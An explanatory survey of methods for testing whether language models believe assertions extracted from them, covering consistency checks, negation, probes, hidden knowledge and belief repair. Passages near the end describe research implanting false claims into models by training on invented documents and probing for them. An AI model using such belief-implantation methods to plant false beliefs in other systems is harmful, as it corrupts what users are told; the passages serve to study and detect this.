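| Test | Question to the model | Answer that fits the assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Does red cloth make bulls angry? | Yes |
| Rewording | Do bulls become aggressive when they see a piece of red fabric? | Yes |
| Negation | Is it false that red cloth makes bulls angry? | No |
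| Consequence | Two people wave identical flags at a bull, one red and one blue. Is the bull more likely to charge at the red one? | Yes |
| Use in a task | Write a packing list for a walk through fields where bulls graze. | Advice against wearing red |

It is best to ask each question several times, always in a new conversation, because earlier answers influence later ones. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that accepted that a poodle is a dog, but changed its answer when the prompt included its earlier wrong answer that a poodle is not a mammal.

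If all the answers fit the assertion, the model believes it in the working sense. If the model generated the triple but answers the direct questions correctly, the triple probably records a common saying that the model can identify as a myth. A model that says yes to both the claim and its negation may tend to agree with whatever it is asked, or may handle negation badly, so those two answers don't show what it believes about bulls.

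A model could also pass the four direct tests and then write a packing list that doesn't mention colour. The model may not use the claim when it writes the list, or other items may have been more important to include. To find out, the inspector can repeat the task with a prompt stating that red cloth angers bulls. If the list still leaves out clothing colours, the task is a poor test of this belief.

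The most important pattern for an audit is the reverse, which direct questions alone would miss. The model calls the claim a myth but still advises walkers not to wear red. Similarly, a model might deny that nurses are usually women but make every nurse in its stories a woman.

### Does the model accept its own answers?

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered that 7 + 8 is 15, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) used this example in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* to introduce generator-validator consistency, which is how often a model's verdict on an answer agrees with what it generated.

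A simple yes-or-no check is easy to pass, because a model that always says yes accepts everything it has written. The model in BeliefBank accepted about 98% of the true statements about plants and animals, but it also accepted false ones, such as "a poodle is a bathroom", and only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true.

Li and colleagues therefore randomized which verdict would count as consistent. For factual questions, they had the model write one correct and one misleading answer, then showed it both in random order and asked it to choose the correct one. When asked for Bruce Willis's real first name, one model wrote "Walter" as the correct answer and "John" as the misleading one. It counted as consistent if it later chose "Walter", whether that was option A or B. Random guessing would be consistent 50% of the time.

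GPT-4 was consistent on 95.3% of the factual questions, and Alpaca-30B, a much weaker open model, on 79.9%. Averaged over all the tasks, which included arithmetic puzzles and writing in character, the figures were 75.8% and 59.9%. Extracted assertions are more like the factual questions, so the averages probably overstate how inconsistent models are on them. But choosing between a good answer and a deliberately bad one may be easier than judging a single claim.

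These models are now history, but the inconsistency isn't. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. In most tests, a model generated something with a certain property and later judged whether it had that property. They corrected the results for chance:

adjusted consistency = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

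A model that agrees with itself 75% of the time scores 0.5 if guessing would give 50% agreement. The average score was 0.89 when the models judged their own examples of a concept and 0.60 when they judged lists of examples. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch, such as being clearly marked, and then denied that the line had all of them.

On this scale, GPT-4's 95.3% on factual questions would be about 0.91. The tests differ too much to show a trend, but these results don't suggest that newer models have stopped contradicting themselves. Some of the disagreement is random. When Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of their tests five times each, on average 92.3% of a test's runs gave its most common result.

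A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how confident the model is. *RankAlign* (2025) proposes comparing scores across all candidate answers to see whether the model is more confident that an answer is correct when it is more likely to generate it. A table with ten answers per question suits this comparison well because it already contains sequence scores. Those scores favour common wordings, so it would make sense to correct them for frequency first, as *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) does with the generator's scores.

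### Rewording and negation

Early language models often changed their answers when a question was reworded. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned models with about 100 million parameters to answer factual questions. On one set of questions, the models gave the same answer to two wordings 69.5% of the time. On another, they did so only 25.8% of the time, but two different answers could both be right for many of those questions, such as which award a person had received.

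In the first set, consistency was 91.8% when the original answer was correct and 61.4% when it was wrong. For models like these, a false row in a table is less likely than a true one to reflect a stable belief.

Current models handle simple rewording much better. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions and four variations of each. When they put a question into the passive voice, the models answered both versions correctly in 94% to nearly 100% of cases.

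An inspector can also keep the question the same and change the text around it. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) added an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before each question. For instance, it put a sentence about tourists at a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. The study collected 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and measured how much the answers shifted.

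Stable answers were more often correct. On CommonsenseQA, averaged over 16 models, a randomly chosen correct answer had a better stability score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 72% of the time. The same comparison gave 64% for agreement among repeated answers to an unchanged question, 63% for paraphrasing, and 54% for the model's own stated confidence. The method may be more useful for finding beliefs than the 72% suggests, because this test penalizes it when a model consistently states a false belief.

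Negation is harder for models than rewording. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of Gu and Chen's original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them. Its accuracy was 94.6% with a single negation and 84.6% with a double negative. GPT-5.4 got all five versions right for 86.6% of the questions, and the reasoning model o4-mini did so for 96.9%.

Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort to high increased its score on questions with several negations from 50% to 94%, but lowered its score on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%, where it began answering that valid conclusions could not be determined. Someone who changes the reasoning effort between tests could mistake its effect for a change in the model's beliefs.

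Open questions with a negation are especially unreliable. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Among cases where the model had answered the ordinary question correctly, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer to the negated question about 40% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time.

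Models more often gave the same answer to a question and its negation when they were more confident in the original answer. Yoon and colleagues explain that a model handles "not" by suppressing the original answer and promoting a default alternative, such as Paris, and that this can fail when the original answer has strong support. So a model that answers "Madrid" when asked both what the capital of Spain is and what it is not may be very confident that Madrid is the capital.

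A negation test should therefore use a plain yes-or-no question with a single negation. It also helps to try the same wording on a claim that nobody doubts, such as "bulls have four legs". If the model gets that wrong too, its answer about red cloth is uninformative.

### Consequences and reasons

A model that believes a claim should also accept what follows from it. Hase and colleagues tested this with pairs such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain". When their models correctly judged the first statement, they also judged the second correctly 85.6% of the time.

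This could mean that the models had learned both facts separately. A stricter check uses only cases where the model gets the consequence wrong. If it denies that vipers have brains, it should also deny that they are vertebrates, because all vertebrates have brains. The models followed this rule only 16.5% of the time, so their answers did little to constrain one another. The test is demanding because the model has already made a mistake in every case.

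The consequence being tested also has to depend on the claim. A bull may charge at a waving flag of any colour, so a question about a red flag alone wouldn't test the belief. The example above adds a blue flag because only the difference in the bull's reaction to the two flags depends on the claim.

Writing such questions by hand is slow, but a model can help. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system that has a model generate reasons for each possible answer to a question. REFLEX then queries the model about whether each reason is true and whether the reasons support the answer. It repeats this for the reasons and adds the negation of every statement. The result is a belief graph, a network of statements joined by rules, averaging more than 350 statements per question.

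In one example, T5-11B, a now-obsolete model, accepted both that spiders give live birth and that they don't. Someone who saw only one of these statements in a table would think the model had a clear view. Across three sets of questions, when the model accepted a rule's premises, it accepted the conclusion 85.7% to 88.2% of the time.

The graph shows which statements the model accepts together. Because the model generates the reasons after its original answer, the graph doesn't show how the model arrived at that answer. Kassner and colleagues make no claim about the model's internal reasoning.

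### Using a claim in a task

There is good evidence that the strongest current models act on what they state when making decisions under uncertainty. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. A model answered 16 prompts about each case. In three, it estimated how likely something was, such as a player being the werewolf, and in the other 13 it made a decision that depended on it.

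Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They estimated the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. These predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, but were much less accurate for weak models. In the best models, one direct question about the probability gave over 90% of the predictive value of all the other answers together, so asking these models directly works fairly well.

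A model's stated probability can leave out some of what the model has inferred. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the patient. The decision gave further evidence of whether the patient had the condition, which it would not have done if the stated probability had included everything the model had inferred. For the strongest models, the decision added only a little.

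These experiments concern particular patients and games, not general claims about everyday life. Their prompts also direct the model to the uncertain fact. A model may act on a belief when the prompt mentions it but overlook it otherwise, as the models in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* often did, so the packing-list prompt doesn't mention red cloth.

The answers can also vary between conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the lines of reasoning. So part of what looks like a belief may form during a single conversation, and an inspector needs to run a task several times before attributing the result to the model in general.

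Even consistent use in tasks doesn't prove belief. Slocum and colleagues tried to make a model believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Their tests included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a bakery and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Across 24 such false claims, a model given the claim only in its instructions often used it in these tasks but frequently abandoned it when challenged. A model trained on documents containing the claim usually defended it through four rounds of debate with another model. An inspector can add a similar challenge to the five tests, especially when the prompt itself might have suggested the claim.

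### Changing one belief to see what else changes

The five tests show whether answers are consistent, but not whether one depends on another. Editing the model can test this. If a model advises against red jackets because of its belief about bulls, changing that belief should remove the advice and leave the rest of the packing list unchanged.

Hase and colleagues edited statements one at a time and checked three kinds of other answers. Changing a model's answer to whether a viper is a vertebrate should affect its answer to whether a viper has a brain, but not its answers to whether a viper is venomous or whether Chile is a country. With their editing method, 75.5% of the logical consequences were correct after an edit. But in a test on facts about people, only 48% of answers to unrelated questions about the same person and 64% of answers to randomly chosen questions stayed the same.

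Another kind of belief graph links one statement to another if editing the first changes the model's answer to the second. One such graph of 10,444 factual claims had 1.88 million links, about 180 per claim. The researchers who built it inspected parts of the graph and could see no reason why some claims affected each other and others didn't.

The graph may reflect the editing method as much as the model. A crude edit can disturb many answers unrelated to the belief, or change one sentence without affecting its consequences. In Llama 3.3 70B, Slocum and colleagues found that direct edits to selected parameters often failed to carry over to related tasks, whereas the effects of training on 40,000 invented documents usually did. If an edit doesn't affect the packing list, the inspector should therefore try another editing method before concluding that the advice has a different source.

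### Repairing contradictions

BeliefBank stores a model's yes-or-no answers and repairs those that conflict. Each answer has a weight based on the model's confidence, and each rule connecting two statements also has a weight. A constraint solver looks for the set of answers with the smallest total penalty, which is the sum of the weights of the answers it reverses and the rules the final answers break.

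Suppose a model accepts "a poodle is a dog" with a weight of 0.9 and rejects "a poodle has a tail" with a weight of 0.3. A rule with a weight of 0.8 states that dogs have tails. There are four possible combinations:

| A poodle is a dog | A poodle has a tail | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | 0.8 (breaks the rule) |
| True | True | 0.3 (reverses the answer about the tail) |
| False | False | 0.9 (reverses the answer about the dog) |
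| False | True | 1.2 (reverses both) |

The solver chooses the second row and records that poodles have tails. If the model had rejected that statement with a weight of 0.85, the smallest penalty would be 0.8, and the solver would leave the contradiction in place.

Kassner and colleagues tested BeliefBank on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 rules drawn largely from ConceptNet. The solver raised consistency from 72.5% to 96.0%. Accuracy rose from 69.3 to 85.8 out of 100, on a score that combines the share of true statements the system accepts with the share of accepted statements that are true.

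Both results favour the solver because it tries to satisfy the same rules that define consistency, and Kassner and colleagues also used those rules to work out many of the correct answers. Making a model's statements agree with one another doesn't necessarily make them true. In REFLEX, where the model wrote most of its own rules, consistency on one set of questions rose by a similar amount, from 87.0% to 96.1%, but accuracy hardly changed (79.4% before and 79.9% after).

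### What repair removes

Like filtering with a critic, repair makes the statements more usable but removes evidence about the model. In BeliefBank, the model's answers classed a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate. The solver correctly reversed the answer about vertebrates, but the repaired collection no longer shows that the model made this error.

Repair can also add claims that the model rejected. The model correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but the solver reversed this answer because several rules weakly suggested that a rat is a cat. For example, rats have tails, and the model had also accepted that they catch mice. Treating the repaired statement as the model's belief would attribute the solver's mistake to the model.

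Training a model to be consistent has a similar drawback. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-30B only on cases where its answers and its verdicts on them agreed, which raised its consistency from 60% to 93%. This also improved its answers, but it produced a different model, whose consistency is weak evidence about the original. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* warns that earlier methods of reducing the disagreement between answers and verdicts can suppress correct responses.

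More consistent models can even make more mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared their ten models on a collection of medical errors that doctors had confirmed. Models with higher consistency scores repeated more of these errors, even after allowing for their accuracy on medical exam questions. Within a single model, however, consistency on a topic did not predict errors on that topic. With only ten models, the pattern could have many causes. Some models may readily approve whatever they have written, which would make them look consistent and also let their errors through.

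Like a critic's scores, the repaired answers can go in a separate column, along with the rules behind each change and all the test results. Running all five tests on a table of 1.4 million assertions would take at least seven million prompts, so a more practical approach is to ask the yes-or-no question for every row and save the other tests for sensitive topics and surprising claims. Sorting the rows by disagreement between the original assertion and the yes-or-no answer would then bring many contradictions to the top.

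## Comparing extracted statements with the model's internal representations

Asking a model more questions only compares its outputs with one another, so it can't show directly whether the model's computation treats a claim as true. A model may also encode a fact that it never generates, so the extracted table has no row for it. Researchers can examine the computation directly if they have the model's parameters, as they do for GPT2-XL and Llama. Outsiders can't do this for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, which were used to build the latest versions of GPTKB.

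### What a probe can detect

While a model processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. These numbers, known as activations, depend on the text, whereas the parameters stay the same. A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that predicts some property of the text from the activations. A truth probe predicts whether a statement is true, usually with a formula like this:

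p(true) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b)

Here h₁ to h_d are the activations at one layer, often those for the statement's last token. The weights w and the constant b come from training the probe on statements labelled true or false. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0. A statement with activations of 1.5 and 1.0 scores σ(2), or 0.88, and one with 0.2 and 1.4 scores σ(−1), or 0.27.

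To examine the row about bulls, an inspector could train a probe on plain facts the model surely gets right, then apply it to "Red cloth makes bulls angry". A high score would suggest that the model encodes this false claim much as it encodes true ones.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews why even a very accurate probe can mislead. The probe may have learned the task by itself instead of reading the answer from the model. One control is to retrain it on random labels, which it can get right only by memorizing them. If it scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, the model's activations explain little of its success. This control works best for properties of single words, so it is of limited use for truth, which is a property of whole statements.

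A probe can also detect a property that only correlates with truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes probes that were over 80% accurate on simple statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the data also included negated statements, even with some negations in the training set. The probes may have detected whether a sentence resembled something in an encyclopedia. Such a probe would be especially misleading about popular myths, because their wording is familiar too.

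Even if a probe detects truth, the model may not use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where some property was the same in every example, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still predict the property from the models' activations.

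To test whether a model uses information in its activations, an inspector has to change the activations and observe the output. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of a model that chooses between "is" and "are". If erasing information about whether the subject is singular or plural makes the model choose the wrong verb, the model was using that information. For the claim about bulls, an inspector could shift the relevant activations towards "false" and see whether the model stops advising walkers against red jackets.

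### Answers that a model knows but doesn't generate

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to test whether models know more facts than they express. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above plausible wrong ones. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every wrong one and calculate

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

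K depends on how the answers are scored. An external score uses only the probabilities of the model's outputs, such as the probability of generating an answer or of calling a proposed answer correct. An internal score can also use the model's activations. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher K than every external score.

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows the scores from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model.

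| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

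By this definition, Gemma has perfect knowledge of the answer, although it would usually answer "BMW". But the probe gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct. A K of 1 requires only that the right answers rank highest, not that the model treats them as true.

The full experiment covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question, and the researchers added the recorded answer if it was missing. They trained the probe on other questions that the model could answer, pairing the right answer with a wrong one that the model had also produced. This teaches the probe to distinguish between answers to the same question, not just to detect which questions are easy for the model.

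K was higher with the probe than with any external score, for every model and every relation. The average difference from the best external score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Of the external scores, the model's probability of calling an answer correct always worked best, so these models can recognize answers they are unlikely to generate.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the recorded answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it. The share was still 7.2% when counting only those questions where the model also generated no correct answer in any wording and gave the recorded one a probability below 1%.

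The probe can't have found these answers simply by favouring probable ones, since the model gave them almost no probability. It might have favoured names of real people and companies over names the model had invented, which would exaggerate the amount of hidden knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues also asked each question in only one wording and didn't test related facts. Still, the results are good evidence that a model can contain the information even if it fails to generate the answer in 1,000 attempts.

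### What this means for recall

The table from GPT2-XL trained on ConceptNet had a recall of only 7.3%, but the model may well encode many of the missing reference sentences. Recall measures the share of the reference set that the extraction produced, which can be smaller than the share the model knows. Generating more answers would help recover statements that just missed the top ten, but not those the model almost never generates.

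An inspector could also measure whether the model recognizes true statements. If (zebra, HasA, stripes) is missing from a table, the inspector can compare the model's probability of calling "zebras have stripes" correct with its probability of calling "zebras have spots" correct. Reporting both the share of statements the model generates and the share it recognizes would separate facts it merely fails to generate from facts it probably doesn't know. This method would also work without access to activations, as long as the provider reveals token probabilities.

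The amount of hidden commonsense knowledge is unknown. Gekhman and colleagues chose relations with one correct answer that is hard to guess, whereas a commonsense question, such as where a rabbit can be, can have many correct answers. For commonsense, the limit of ten answers per question may explain more of the missing statements than hidden knowledge does.

### Reading objects from a subject's activations

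A truth probe needs a complete statement to judge. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, instead tried to read the object directly from the activations for the subject. When a model processes "Miles Davis plays the", its middle layers have already added information about Miles Davis to the activations for his name. Later layers turn some of this into the answer, "trumpet". Hernandez and colleagues tested whether a simple formula could replace those later layers:

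o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the list of activations for the subject's last token at a middle layer, and o is the final list, from which the model predicts the first token of the object. The table W describes how o changes when s changes slightly, and b is a constant list. Hernandez and colleagues calculated W and b from the model, averaging over eight example subjects for each relation. The factor β corrects for W underestimating the change. This method doesn't train a classifier, which avoids the risk that the classifier learns the task by itself.

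They measured faithfulness, which is how often the formula predicted the same token as the full model for new subjects. They also ran the formula in reverse to find a change to s that would make the model give a different object. After such a change, GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, completed "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar". This shows that the model uses the information in s, which an ordinary probe can't show.

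For 48% of the 47 relations, the formula matched GPT-J's answer for most subjects. It failed for other relations that GPT-J could complete. For example, GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched more than 6% of those answers. So if a formula like this can't find an object, the model may encode it in a more complicated way.

Eight of the relations were commonsense, including the colours of fruit, the places where people in various jobs work, and the tools for various tasks. The formula worked for some of these, but it was a poor fit for tools. The evidence is thin, because there were only 374 examples in total and GPT-J completed 219 of them correctly, including only about ten on the colour of a fruit's flesh. Some relations are also easy to match by chance because they have few possible answers, such as the phase of a substance. Seven more relations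 covered stereotypes, such as the gender a model associates with an occupation, so the method could in principle be applied to the assumption that nurses are women.

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread in OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model. The formula matched the model's answers for 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. The researchers could largely predict which relations the formula would work for from what the model was likely to say about a subject after the neutral phrase "is known for". In other words, the formula tends to work when the object is already prominent in the activations for the subject.

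Prominence probably also affects which facts an open-ended extraction contains. When the model wrote freely about a city, it mentioned the country 96% of the time, but when it wrote about a person, it mentioned the father only 11% of the time. Asking the model to list every fact about a person would probably miss the father in many cases where a direct question could retrieve his name.

Rohweder and colleagues excluded relations about occupations and tasks, so they can't say whether the same holds for commonsense. They also warn against relying on the first token. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer about where they had studied began with "University", and predicting that word doesn't show which university the full answer would name.

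Hernandez and colleagues also used the formula to look for facts that a model's output contradicts. They wrote a false sentence twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", and had GPT-J complete it a third time. Across 11,891 such prompts, all about facts that GPT-J got right without the distraction, its most probable answer was correct only 2% of the time. The formula gave the correct answer 54% of the time when applied to the activations for the subject, such as "England". A false row in an extracted table can therefore come from a model that encodes the correct answer, particularly if the solved examples in the prompt pushed it towards another one.

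### Implanting a claim and testing for belief

Nobody knows in advance whether a model believes an ordinary assertion. Slocum and colleagues got around this by implanting false claims in different ways, so they could compare claims a model had only been told with claims it had learned in training. When challenged, models usually maintained the claims from training but often abandoned the others.

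Truth probes did not show this difference clearly. Slocum and colleagues trained them on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B for 200 true and false answers to general knowledge questions. With either method, the probes mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false, except when the implanted claim was one of the most obviously false. A standard probe can therefore classify a claim as true whether the model will defend it or soon drop it, and an inspector who relied on the probe would count both kinds of claim as beliefs.

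In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine facts. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and left another 20 topics unaltered. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe identified most of the false claims, including many that had come from documents. It missed the most plausible ones, such as an invented report that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

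Slocum and colleagues caution that a difference in activations does not prove disbelief. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe relied partly on activations associated with how normal a text seems. The probe may therefore have detected the documents' style rather than whether the model believed the claim.

Fine-tuning on triples also implants statements, so the results of Slocum and colleagues bear on knowledge models too. They found that models used a claim in other contexts more after training on varied documents than after training on paraphrases of a single text. COMET-style models learn from short statements in one format, so they may learn to complete a triple without using it anywhere else. Da and colleagues measured parameter changes in T5, but those measurements can't settle whether this happens because they don't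 show what the changes do. Researchers could test it directly by adding invented triples to the training set and then asking questions that depend on them.

### What would make a representation a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal representation a belief. Each is a matter of degree.

| Condition | Requirement | A check for the claim about bulls |
|---|---|---|
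| Accuracy | A probe's readings are mostly right where the model should know the facts | The probe gives high scores to plain truths, such as that cows eat grass |
| Coherence | Readings are consistent across rewordings, negations and combinations | The claim and its negation get opposite readings |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading works for different subjects | A probe trained on cities also works on animals |
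| Use | The representation helps to determine the output | Shifting the activations towards "false" changes the model's advice to walkers |

None of these is enough by itself. A representation of what most people in the West believe, for example, could be accurate and coherent on almost any test set, since researchers can only test statements whose truth is settled. The problem is serious for commonsense knowledge, where truth and popular opinion nearly always coincide. If a probe gave the claim about bulls a high score, the model might believe the claim, or it might only represent that many people do. Testing the probe on myths that the model reliably rejects would help distinguish these explanations.

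Some evidence suggests that models don't represent truth uniformly across statements. Herrmann and Levinstein cite research in which different activation patterns marked truth in ordinary and negated statements about cities. A model might therefore track truth piecemeal, with no single representation for a probe to find.

On this account, an extracted assertion is only a reason to look for a belief. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that a model's behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs, partly because they thought that behaviour was too limited. In later experiments by Smolin and Wilder, one number per case predicted many of a model's estimates and decisions, which suggests that behaviour can reveal more than Herrmann and Levinstein expected.

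### Definitions of knowledge and views that deny belief

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) applies five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. An extracted assertion is enough to show that a model knows something only under the most permissive reading of one of them, on which a model knows whatever it states. In a survey, 84% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists rejected the underlying definition, and Fierro and colleagues advise against using it because it makes knowledge indistinguishable from assertion.

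The other four definitions of knowledge require more than an extracted statement. All four require the claim to be true, so a false assertion can be evidence of belief but not of knowledge. One also requires the model to believe everything that follows from the claim, and another requires the belief to lead to correct predictions on relevant matters. A third requires a justification, such as sound reasoning or a source in the training data. The last requires the model to have reached the claim by aiming at the truth, which nobody yet knows how to test well.

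Fierro and colleagues illustrate the difference with Llama 3, which affirmed that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but denied that mammals lay eggs. These answers are contradictory, so they don't meet the definition that requires full consistency. They do meet the one based on predictions, because most mammals don't lay eggs. The prediction-based definition suits commonsense better, because requiring full consistency would count almost any generalization with exceptions as unknown.

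The survey, which had 105 respondents, also asked whether language models currently know anything. Among philosophers, 11% said yes and 54% said no, while computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 34% saying yes and 31% no. More people in both groups accepted that language models could know things in theory.

Some philosophers deny that language models can have beliefs. Millière and Buckner describe the view that attributing beliefs to them is a category error, like attributing beliefs to a dictionary. On this view, an extracted assertion is evidence only of how the model produces text and perhaps of what its training text contained. A milder version treats talk of a model's beliefs as a useful fiction. Under either view, the extracted assertions can still help predict what the model will write.

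Herrmann and Levinstein reject the common argument that language models have no beliefs because they only predict the next token. They reply that this confuses the goal of training with the means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track many truths because doing so helped them survive. Tracking truth could similarly help a model predict text. This shows that models could have beliefs, but only experiments can show whether a particular model does.

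Other philosophers attribute beliefs to a model if doing so best explains its behaviour as a whole. For them, an extracted assertion is one piece of behaviour, and it is stronger evidence of belief if the model's other answers and decisions fit it. The working definition of belief as consistent affirmation and use is close to this view. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further, arguing that a model's answering a question already presupposes beliefs. Their argument applies more naturally to a chatbot's reply than to a triple from a knowledge model, because a knowledge model has to supply an object even for senseless questions.

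Millière and Buckner also report an objection that applies to sequence scores. Models assign output probabilities to strings of tokens, whereas beliefs are about what the strings mean, and there is no agreed way to derive degrees of belief from those probabilities.

### What one can infer from an extracted assertion

Even people who disagree about whether models have beliefs can agree on most of the inferences below.

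| Observation | What one may conclude | What one may not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The assertion appears once | The model can produce it with this prompt and decoding method | That it is true, that the model would affirm it elsewhere, or that it comes from pretraining |
| It recurs across samples, wordings and runs | The model produces it reliably under these conditions | That it is true, or that the model represents it as true and doesn't just repeat a saying |
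| The same object appears for many subjects | The model or the search procedure favours this object | That the model has a separate belief about each subject |
| It is missing from one table | The extraction didn't produce it, or a filter removed it | That the model lacks the information or rejects the claim |
| It is missing from many samples and wordings | The model is unlikely to generate it in response to these prompts | That the model doesn't encode it or wouldn't recognize it |
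| It has a high sequence score | The model finds this wording predictable after this subject and relation | That the model is confident that the claim is true |
| It has a low sequence score | The model finds this wording unlikely | That the model considers the claim false, since a paraphrase may score much higher |
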